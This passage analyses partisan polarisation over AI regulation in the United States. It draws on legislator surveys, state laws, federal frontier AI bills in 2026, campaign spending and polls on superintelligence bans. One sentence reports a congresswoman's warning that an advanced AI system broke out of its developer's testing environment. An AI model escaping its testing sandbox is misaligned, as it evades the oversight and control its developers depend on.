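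Nanotechnology is another reason not to predict lasting division from a brief experiment. People divided by worldview after reading two paragraphs about it, and Braman and colleagues warned that it could become as divisive as nuclear power, though they did not think this was inevitable. Nanotechnology never became a major issue between the American parties.

Years of party messages may have changed opinions about climate change. Republicans have become much more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s, and Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that the cause was a backlash against what Democratic leaders said about it. Short survey experiments cannot reproduce decades of news coverage, so weak effects in them do not rule out a similar change on AI. Republicans might turn against regulation because prominent Democrats support it, even if Republican leaders say little.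 Democrats, whose confidence in AI companies has already fallen, could equally become more hostile to the companies because Trump supports them.

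## Are lawmakers dividing along party lines over AI?

Republican and Democratic lawmakers mostly agree that AI needs rules but often disagree about how strict those rules should be. Republicans also disagree among themselves about whether Congress should stop states from making their own AI rules. Congress has rarely voted on AI, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of politicians, bill sponsorship and public statements, which sometimes conflict.

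### State legislators before ChatGPT

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. They emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of just under 2%. Those who replied may have been unusually interested in AI, and 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

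The parties agreed on broad questions. Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two views, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, while the rest thought the risks would not be too hard to address. Almost all the legislators (96%) supported careful management of AI.

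Democrats and Republicans disagreed about methods. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself, which hardly any Democrats chose. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of giving government more staff and expertise on AI. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-point gap on formal regulation has a margin of error of roughly 17 points. A gap almost certainly existed, but it could have been anywhere from modest to very large.

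Legislators also split by party over some uses of AI. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. The parties were close on self-driving vehicles and personalized recommendations, such as those on social media.

Schiff and colleagues found the opposite pattern on policing among the public that same winter, with strong Democrats supporting police use of AI more than strong Republicans did. The wording may partly explain the contrast, since one question was about risks and benefits and the other was about support for a specific tool. But Democratic legislators probably also hear more often from the academics and campaigners who object to predictive policing. If so, politicians had divided over police AI in the expected way before their voters did.

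### Why some AI laws divide the parties

Jacobson and colleagues also studied AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. They identified four "partisan triggers", features of a bill or its context that can divide the parties.

Whether a bill divides the parties depends partly on how its supporters define the problem. Legislators of both parties dislike secret software, but a bill about racial bias revives an existing partisan argument. Compulsory testing is also more likely to cause conflict than a requirement to tell job applicants that an employer uses AI, because testing costs businesses more and gives officials more power. A contest between business lobbyists and civil rights groups tends to divide legislators along party lines, while academics can reassure both sides. In the survey, each party ranked academics second among seven groups to consult on AI's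 ethical and social effects.

The remaining trigger is the policy area a bill falls into. Criminal justice, education and insurance each have their own committees, lobby groups and long-running disputes, which together form what political scientists call a subsystem. A facial recognition bill could belong to several of these areas. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for steering a bill toward the area where it will meet the least resistance.

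| Law | What it did | Main problem in the debate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened the workings of pretrial risk software to the public | Secrecy | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required employers to get applicants' consent before using AI on interview videos | Privacy and transparency | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Required some employers that use AI in hiring to report applicants' race | Racial bias | Some Republicans opposed |
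| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their algorithms and report on them | Racial discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Several, including bias | Republicans divided |

Idaho's law concerned software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its sponsor, the Republican representative Greg Chaney, originally wanted to require proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents replied that the bias was speculative and that the existing bail system was also unfair. Chaney then dropped the requirement and focused on secrecy. The final law gave the public access to all documents behind the software, with no exception for trade secrets, and a Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

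In Idaho, the bail industry supported regulation. Companies that insure bail lose customers when courts rely on software to release people without bail. The head of their trade group, the American Bail Coalition, helped write the bill. Republican legislators could therefore restrict one industry's product while protecting another industry.

In Colorado two years later, the businesses that would have to obey the law opposed it. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce spoke against the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups spoke in favor, and no academics testified. The debate was about racial discrimination from the start. Democrats passed the bill over Republican opposition, even though it relied on companies testing themselves and included no enforcement.

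Idaho and Colorado differed on all four triggers and in which party was in charge, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Colorado's two laws make a better comparison because the same legislature considered them a year apart. The 2022 facial recognition law was stricter, yet it had support from some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill, so strictness alone does not explain when Republicans object. The 2022 law restricted public agencies instead of private firms, six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

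Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement was shallow. Republicans may accept a duty to notify people because it makes AI respectable and heads off stronger rules, while Democrats may accept it as a first step toward those rules. Illinois fits this account, since Republican opposition appeared once the state moved from asking for consent to collecting data on race. The study probably also overstates agreement, because it covers only bills that became law and leaves out any that died in a party fight.

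### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Republican local officials became much more supportive of regulating AI after the release of ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and another 504 a year later. The share of Republicans who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%. Among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%, so the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16.

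It is less certain that the gap narrowed. Chance would rarely produce a change this large in the raw percentages. But Hatz and colleagues did not find a significant difference between the parties' shifts in their main analysis. That analysis used answers on a five-point scale, adjusted for other characteristics and corrected for the large number of tests. They also interviewed different people each year, so some of the change could come from who agreed to take part.

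Republican and Democratic officials had similar expectations of AI, though Republicans were slightly more pessimistic about its effects on health and quality of life. The parties differed more over remedies, especially those that involved redistributing money. On the five-point scale, Republicans were about 1.7 points less favorable than Democrats to a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and about 1.3 points less favorable to higher corporate taxes. The gap was only about 0.6 points for rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, and there was no significant gap on stricter data privacy.

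These were old disagreements about taxes and welfare, which AI gave officials a new reason to discuss. If AI puts large numbers of people out of work, the parties could therefore move further apart on AI policy even if they agree about the technology itself. More than half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, so many may be open to guidance from national leaders.

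### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that would also have blocked states from regulating AI for ten years. The vote was 215 to 214, with almost every Republican in favor and no Democrats. The vote is poor evidence of a party divide over AI, because members were mainly deciding about taxes and health spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterward that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted against the bill if she had.

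The Senate's version, which the Texas Republican Ted Cruz promoted, let states keep regulating AI if they gave up certain federal funds. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reports that senators voted nearly unanimously that summer to remove it. The count was 99 to 1, and Cruz voted with the majority. While the House vote exaggerates division, this vote exaggerates agreement, because the provision's supporters gained nothing by voting for it once it was certain to lose.

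Many Republicans sincerely objected to the provision. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it, and it would have overridden laws in their states as well as in Democratic ones. The Institute for Family Studies, a research group on marriage and family life, pointed to a Utah law that stops mental health chatbots from advertising to users, and to laws in both Republican and Democratic states against AI-generated child pornography. A conservative who cares about protecting children could see the provision as a favor to technology companies.

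Voters also opposed the moratorium. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports a YouGov survey of 763 people who voted in 2024, in which 55% were opposed, 18% were in favor and 27% were unsure. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points. The institute had criticized the provision, and its question mentioned the ten-year block without giving any argument for it, such as competition with China. When YouGov later asked about blocking state AI laws, the result was much closer.

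In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They hoped to add it to the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Some lawmakers then proposed overriding state laws in exchange for federal rules. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican whose amendment had removed the block in 2025, drafted a bill that, according to its full title, would end "regulatory interstate chaos". But her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* also describes a duty of care that would require AI developers to take steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Her position is consistent if her objection in 2025 was to removing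 the states' rules without replacing them.

In June 2026, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan offered a similar trade. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading AI companies would have had to undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan had sponsored it.

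### State laws on the most advanced AI

None of the laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied deals with frontier AI (the most capable systems) or the catastrophes it might cause. States began to pass such laws only later. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsor's summary of a July 2026 federal bill listed three such laws that the bill would override: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

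Democrats control the legislature and the governorship in all three states, so they could have passed these laws without any Republican votes. The laws' passage therefore doesn't show whether the parties agreed or divided, which depends on how the Republican minorities voted. Democratic control also complicates the federal dispute, because a Republican in Congress who votes to override these laws may be objecting to rules that Democrats wrote in California and New York, regardless of his views on AI safety.

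California's Democrats also disagreed among themselves. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state agency to oversee their developers. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it, though he agreed in his veto message that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (quoted in Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. As in Idaho and Illinois, a disclosure rule succeeded where a more demanding one had met resistance, but here the resistance came from within the governing party.

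### Sponsors of the federal bills

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Without votes by the full House, bill sponsorship is the best record of where members of Congress stand. The record is imperfect because members risk little by sponsoring a bill that may never come to a vote, and sponsors are rarely typical of their party.

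The clearest case of cooperation was the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican sponsors (Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin) and three Democrats (Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam). The bill would have required large developers to manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. According to the BillTrack50 summary, the Secretary of Commerce could have halted a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while leaving states free to protect consumers and children.

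The sponsors' arguments did not split neatly by party. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), Franklin praised the bill for sparing small companies "unnecessary federal red tape", as one might expect of a Republican. But Peters, a Democrat, praised it for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork", and Houchin, a Republican, warned that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

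This alliance did not last in its original form. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the revised bill with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The table also includes the original FRONTIER Act.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main measures | Overrides stronger state laws? |
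|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Yes, on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | No |
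| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and liability for harm | No |

Between July and December, the FRONTIER Act lost both its override of state laws and its Republican sponsors. One loss may have caused the other, since a single national standard was a large part of what the bill offered Republicans. However, Trahan was still talking to Obernolte in December. The midterm elections had also left Democrats about to take control of Congress, so she had less need to compromise. Many advocates also wanted to preserve state laws. Groups as different as Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies signed a September letter to Senate leaders demanding this, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

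Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three current bills, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy stressed that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to adopt safeguards of their own. Respect for states' powers is a traditional Republican principle, and here it leads to more regulation. Maloy's sponsorship suggests that Republicans don't simply prefer weaker rules, but she is one of more than 200 Republicans in the House, so her support may reflect little more than her own views.

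Senator Schiff has sponsored several AI bills, so his record gives a better idea of what attracts Republicans. The Office of Senator John Curtis' *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks* describes a bill Schiff introduced with Curtis, a Utah Republican. In July, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) announced another bill, with the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, to help AI companies share information about attacks by foreign adversaries. Schiff has no Republican partner on the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval of new models.

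This pattern fits Jacobson and colleagues' triggers well. Child safety and foreign threats are problems Republicans already want to solve, whereas a licensing system greatly expands the government's role. But by the same reasoning, no Republican should have sponsored the SAFE AI Act, and one did, so the triggers are at best tendencies.

Bipartisan work on safety has continued in the Senate but has produced less. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Of the three main frontier bills in December, only Schiff's came from a senator.

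In Congress, support for an outright ban comes from the left. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) says the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Voters in the two parties supported a conditional ban almost equally in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, so the sponsors' politics are a poor guide to which voters might accept one. But if Sanders becomes closely associated with the idea, some Republicans may come to see it as left-wing.

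### Trump's statements and his administration's actions

Trump gave Republicans no consistent position on AI to follow in the autumn of 2026. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

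Trump's administration has been stricter than some of these statements suggest. Hashim and colleagues write that the approval requirement in the MONITOR Act, a Democratic senator's bill, would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They also report that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

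Republicans may still vote against it, because the administration can drop an informal practice whenever it likes, while a law would bind it and every later president. But Trump's speeches are an unreliable measure of how far apart the parties are, and a Republican voter who takes cues from him could find a quotation to support either side.

Other politicians have been more consistent, and the two parties' messages are fairly similar. In op-eds that Hashim and colleagues summarize, the Republican representative Nathaniel Moran argues that his party should respond to voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast, and Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the safeguards voters want. Both think voters want protection, and they differ mainly over how important speed is. The two parties' supporters also differed over speed in the polls.

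### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

AI became a prominent issue in the November 2026 elections, and candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centers, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. These are mostly concerns about AI's effects on daily life. A candidate can promise to keep a data center out of the county without taking a position on whether the government should license frontier models.

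Democrats won both houses by wide margins, but AI does not seem to have been the reason. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The result will still affect AI policy, because from January 2027 Democrats will choose which bills reach the floor. The frontier AI bills stalled in committee will lapse when the current Congress ends that month, but their sponsors can reintroduce them, and Democratic leaders could then bring them to a vote.

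Trump can veto whatever Democrats pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats will need either his signature or many Republican votes, so they have a reason to keep negotiating with members like Obernolte and Maloy. But if they decide that a veto would help them in the 2028 campaign, they have a reason to pass a bill that few Republicans can support. The resulting party-line vote would reflect election strategy as much as any disagreement about AI.

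## Where do AI safety advocates and their opponents stand politically?

People who work on AI safety mostly lean left, but the campaign to limit AI also has prominent conservative supporters. The AI industry and its safety-minded critics each spend money on candidates from both parties. So far, activists and donors have disagreed about AI more within the parties than between them.

### The politics of AI safety communities

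Many people in AI safety come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways to do good, or LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking and AI. The two communities overlap, and neither has many conservatives. In a 2024 survey of 2,078 effective altruists, 70% leaned left, 12% placed themselves in the center, 7% identified as libertarians and 4.5% leaned right.

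The share of respondents who called themselves left, rather than center-left, fell between 2022 and 2024, and the number of respondents fell by about 40%. The shift probably came more from people changing their minds than from left-wing members leaving the movement. Of the 228 people who called themselves left in 2022 and gave their politics again in 2024, 27% had moved to the center-left. Left-wing members were also about as likely as centrists to stop answering the survey.

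Many LessWrong readers are libertarians. *2022 Survey Results*, a summary of that year's reader survey, lists 34% as libertarians and 27% as liberals. In the 2024 survey, 36% chose liberal, 28% libertarian and 5% conservative. Only 279 people took part in 2024, compared with more than 3,000 in 2016, and the fall in the libertarian share since 2022 is small enough to be due to chance.

AE Studio, a company that does some AI safety work, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists outside that field. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend. About 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive, while four researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and a similar forum for effective altruists, so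 researchers who avoid those sites were unlikely to take part.

No good data exist on the politics of AI researchers as a whole. The largest and longest-running series of surveys in the field, described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, focuses on when AI will match human abilities and how good or bad the consequences will be.

Political donations are a poor measure of AI company employees' political views. The 2019 analysis *Political Views of Employees of AI Companies* found that these employees favored candidates with liberal positions on almost every issue. But most employees never donate, and a few large gifts can dominate the totals. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, employees of Google DeepMind gave at least $320,000 to federal races over two years, and one engineer gave $250,000 of that.

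Donors may also care more about a candidate's AI policy than about party. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic employees had donated more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, an average of over $12,500 per donor, which implies only about 70 donors. They favored Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, Democrats who had sponsored frontier AI bills in New York and California, so their donations do not show how they would vote if AI were not an issue.

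### Arguments for and against limits

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, calls developing it "a moral obligation" (quoted in Toscano and Stone, 2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*). People who share his view are often called accelerationists. They can point out that delay has victims too, though nobody can identify them. If AI could find a cancer drug in 2030 and regulation held it back until 2035, the patients who died in between would never know that it could have saved them. The argument is weaker against limits on superintelligence, because a delayed drug still arrives eventually, whereas humanity might not recover from losing control of AI.

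Some accelerationists want the government to help AI companies, not just leave them alone. David Sacks, an investor who became the White House's AI adviser, said the United States must "do everything we can to help our companies win". A strict libertarian could object to this as favoritism toward an industry.

Libertarians have a separate reason to oppose AI regulation, since they fear what the state would do with the power. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence would criminalize AI systems that people already use. Licensing also gives officials leverage over companies. For example, if Anthropic had needed a federal license to release its models, it would have found it harder to refuse the Defense Department's demands in their dispute over military use. But a company that controlled superintelligence could also threaten people's freedom,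 so a libertarian might still support some limits.

Populist conservatives are more worried about the companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, says AI is working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Religious conservatives are also concerned about family life and human control. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, warned against rushing to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A conservative can support free markets in most areas and still think they fail with AI. For example, a company can profit when a lonely child becomes attached to a chatbot, while the child's parents deal with the consequences.

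Hawley's complaint closely resembles the left's. At a gathering of union leaders in April 2026, Sanders said of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other billionaires that "what they want to do is replace human workers", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous". Unions have a particular reason to act early, because if AI makes workers easy to replace, they may lose the bargaining power to demand a share of the wealth it creates.

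Many safety advocates avoid party labels. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, objects to treating the debate as "a struggle between so called doomers and optimists". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that AI developers should have to take adequate safety measures because they themselves say their technology could cause human extinction. People with different views on inequality, religion or the size of government could all accept this argument if they take the risk seriously, though some of Trump's officials do not.

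### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, launched the public *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until both scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public clearly supports building it.

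Signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, the top military officer under George W. Bush and Obama. Support for a ban therefore crosses ideological lines, at least among prominent people. The list doesn't show how common that support is on either side, because organizers choose whom to approach and a few famous names from each party are enough to make a coalition look broad. The total number of signatures, which the Future of Life Institute puts at 134,015, doesn't show this either, because anyone who agreed could sign.

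The wording also made agreement easier. The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban, how the public would give its consent or how many scientists would count as a consensus, so a socialist who wants a powerful public regulator and an evangelical who distrusts Washington could both sign it. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while other supporters wanted a ban.

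The statement divided the right more visibly than it divided Republicans from Democrats. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that one signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, was among Trump's earliest supporters. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science policy director, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and Sacks had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering".

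The Future of Life Institute released a poll at the same time, described in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Those who said "never" made up 30% of the sample, so nearly half of the 64% wanted to go further than the statement. The published summary does not break the results down by party, but a majority that large could not have come from one party alone unless that party's supporters made up almost two-thirds of the sample.

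### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

A second statement, in March 2026, was a harder test because people had to agree on much more. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, including a similar ban on superintelligence, criminal penalties for executives whose AI causes catastrophic harm, and a rule against AI monopolies. It also opposes legal personhood for AI and designing AI systems that would deserve it.

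Organizations that endorsed it include the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, and the left-wing consumer advocate Ralph Nader joined them.

Different principles appeal to different members of this coalition. Unions can point to the demand for broad sharing of AI's economic benefits, religious groups to the protection of family and faith, and civil libertarians to the sections on privacy and free speech. But each group also had to endorse the others' priorities. For example, conservative groups signed a document against corporate concentration, which suggests they have moved away from simply trusting markets.

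The endorsers agree less on how to carry out these ideas. The declaration doesn't settle whether Congress or the states should regulate AI, or whether sharing the benefits requires higher taxes. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, said the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. So the coalition could break up over an actual bill.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 on the declaration's ideas. Of these voters, 80% preferred an approach based on human control and accountability, and 10% preferred fast development with few rules. The human-control approach had the support of 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Donald Trump voters. Only 14% of Trump voters preferred fast development.

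The question probably exaggerates support for the declaration. Its full wording, in *AI Principles* (2026), shows that an advocacy group wrote both options. The first combines human control with protecting children, guaranteeing privacy rights and preventing concentrated power. The second combines fast progress with narrow legal liability and low barriers for business. Neither option fits someone who wants an off switch but dislikes lawsuits. Support was lower for the ban on superintelligence by itself, with 69% in favor, 9% against and 24% unsure, while 83% agreed that people must be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly.

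### Voters' reactions to public figures' statements

Toscano and Stone tested some of these arguments without revealing who had made them. Their survey for the Institute for Family Studies covered almost 6,200 people, including a national sample and larger samples from six states, five of them Republican-leaning. Respondents read statements by five public figures in random order. The table shows the share of voters who agreed with each statement.

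| Speaker | Main claim | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must exercise moral judgment in their work | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI harms workers and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

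Andreessen's statement also drew the most opposition of the three favorable ones, with 31% disagreeing, compared with 21% for Sacks's and 18% for Altman's. Toscano and Stone call it polarizing and suggest that more people may actually disagree than agree, but their result is closer to a tie, with 37% taking neither side. An even split among all voters also doesn't show that the parties disagree, since Republicans and Democrats could each have divided the same way.

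The statements also differ in more than their attitude to AI. Asking builders to use moral judgment requires almost nothing of the government, so many accelerationists could agree with the pope. Andreessen made two bold claims, and a voter who loves AI might still reject a duty to develop it. The results show at most that voters find sweeping praise of AI less persuasive than a call for care. Hawley's result is more surprising, because 44% endorsed a harsh attack on AI without knowing whether it came from the left or the right.

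The institute takes sides in this debate. It opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws, and both it and Toscano signed the declaration in March. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word the questions neutrally and note that several respondents accused the survey of favoring the AI industry. These complaints are weak evidence of balance, because people who complain in a comment box are likely to feel strongly about AI.

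### Campaign groups in 2026

The largest campaign groups on each side of the AI debate set up separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reported that the main industry group, Leading the Future, has backing from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Andreessen's firm, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. The group had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), it then gave $10 million each to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones.

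Its main rival is Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules and has three associated super PACs. Anthropic gave it $20 million in early 2026, and Transformer's election tracker lists a total of $40 million from the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the group's bipartisan super PAC. The contest is therefore partly between AI companies, so its results do not simply measure how AI safety fares against the industry.

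Both networks have spent more on Democratic races than on Republican ones, in similar proportions. The table uses Los Angeles Times figures that Futurism reported before the elections.

| Network | Spending on Democrats | Spending on Republicans | Democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $14.1 million | $8 million | 64% |
| Public First | $11 million | $5.2 million | 68% |

These totals may include ads attacking candidates as well as ads supporting them. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker of campaign filings, counted $8.6 million spent against Democrats by June 22 and $98,000 against Republicans. This gap doesn't necessarily show a preference for Republicans. The general election campaign had barely begun, so much of the money spent against Democrats probably went to help one Democrat beat another in a primary. The tracker also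 counted more money supporting Democrats ($21.6 million) than Republicans ($16.8 million).

The safety side also backed candidates from both parties. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the safety side's Democratic super PAC had spent about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and nearly $470,000 on Bores by the spring. Its Republican super PAC had spent roughly $250,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

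Meta built a third network, mainly to fight state AI laws. It put $45 million into a bipartisan group and another $65 million into two super PACs, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

Before the elections, Transformer suggested that individual donations from AI company employees could give the safety side an overlooked advantage, because they can fund candidates' campaigns directly, unlike super PAC money. The number of favored candidates who won would not show whether either kind of money mattered, since a group can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

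### Splits within the parties

The fight over AI doesn't seem to be mainly between Republicans and Democrats. The industry has spent millions on Democratic races and safety advocates have supported a Republican senator, so both seem to think they can find allies in either party. Hawley is also closer to Sanders than to Sacks on what AI will do to workers.

There are signs that this could change. According to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Trump administration officials accused Anthropic of being "woke" during its dispute with the Pentagon. Employees' donations could encourage that view. Transformer lists $274,451 in donations from Google employees to candidates in AI-related races, and about 7% of that went to Republicans, nearly all of it to Ricketts. Republicans who see that safety advocates are mostly progressive might come to distrust AI safety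 itself, even though Bannon and Beck support it.

Among voters, the clearest evidence of a split within a party comes from an experiment in Toscano and Stone's survey. Each respondent considered a candidate whose party, Republican or Democratic, and single position on AI were chosen at random, then reported whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both parties' voters favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children.

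In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican voters turned against Republican candidates who wanted to block state AI laws, while in the states where he did worst, they favored those candidates. Toscano and Stone compared these groups only after noticing that Republicans in their focus states differed from Republicans elsewhere, so the pattern needs confirmation in a new survey. People are also poor judges of what would change their vote. But if the pattern holds, Republican politicians in the safest seats risk the most by siding with the AI industry against their states, because voters who object could support a primary challenger.
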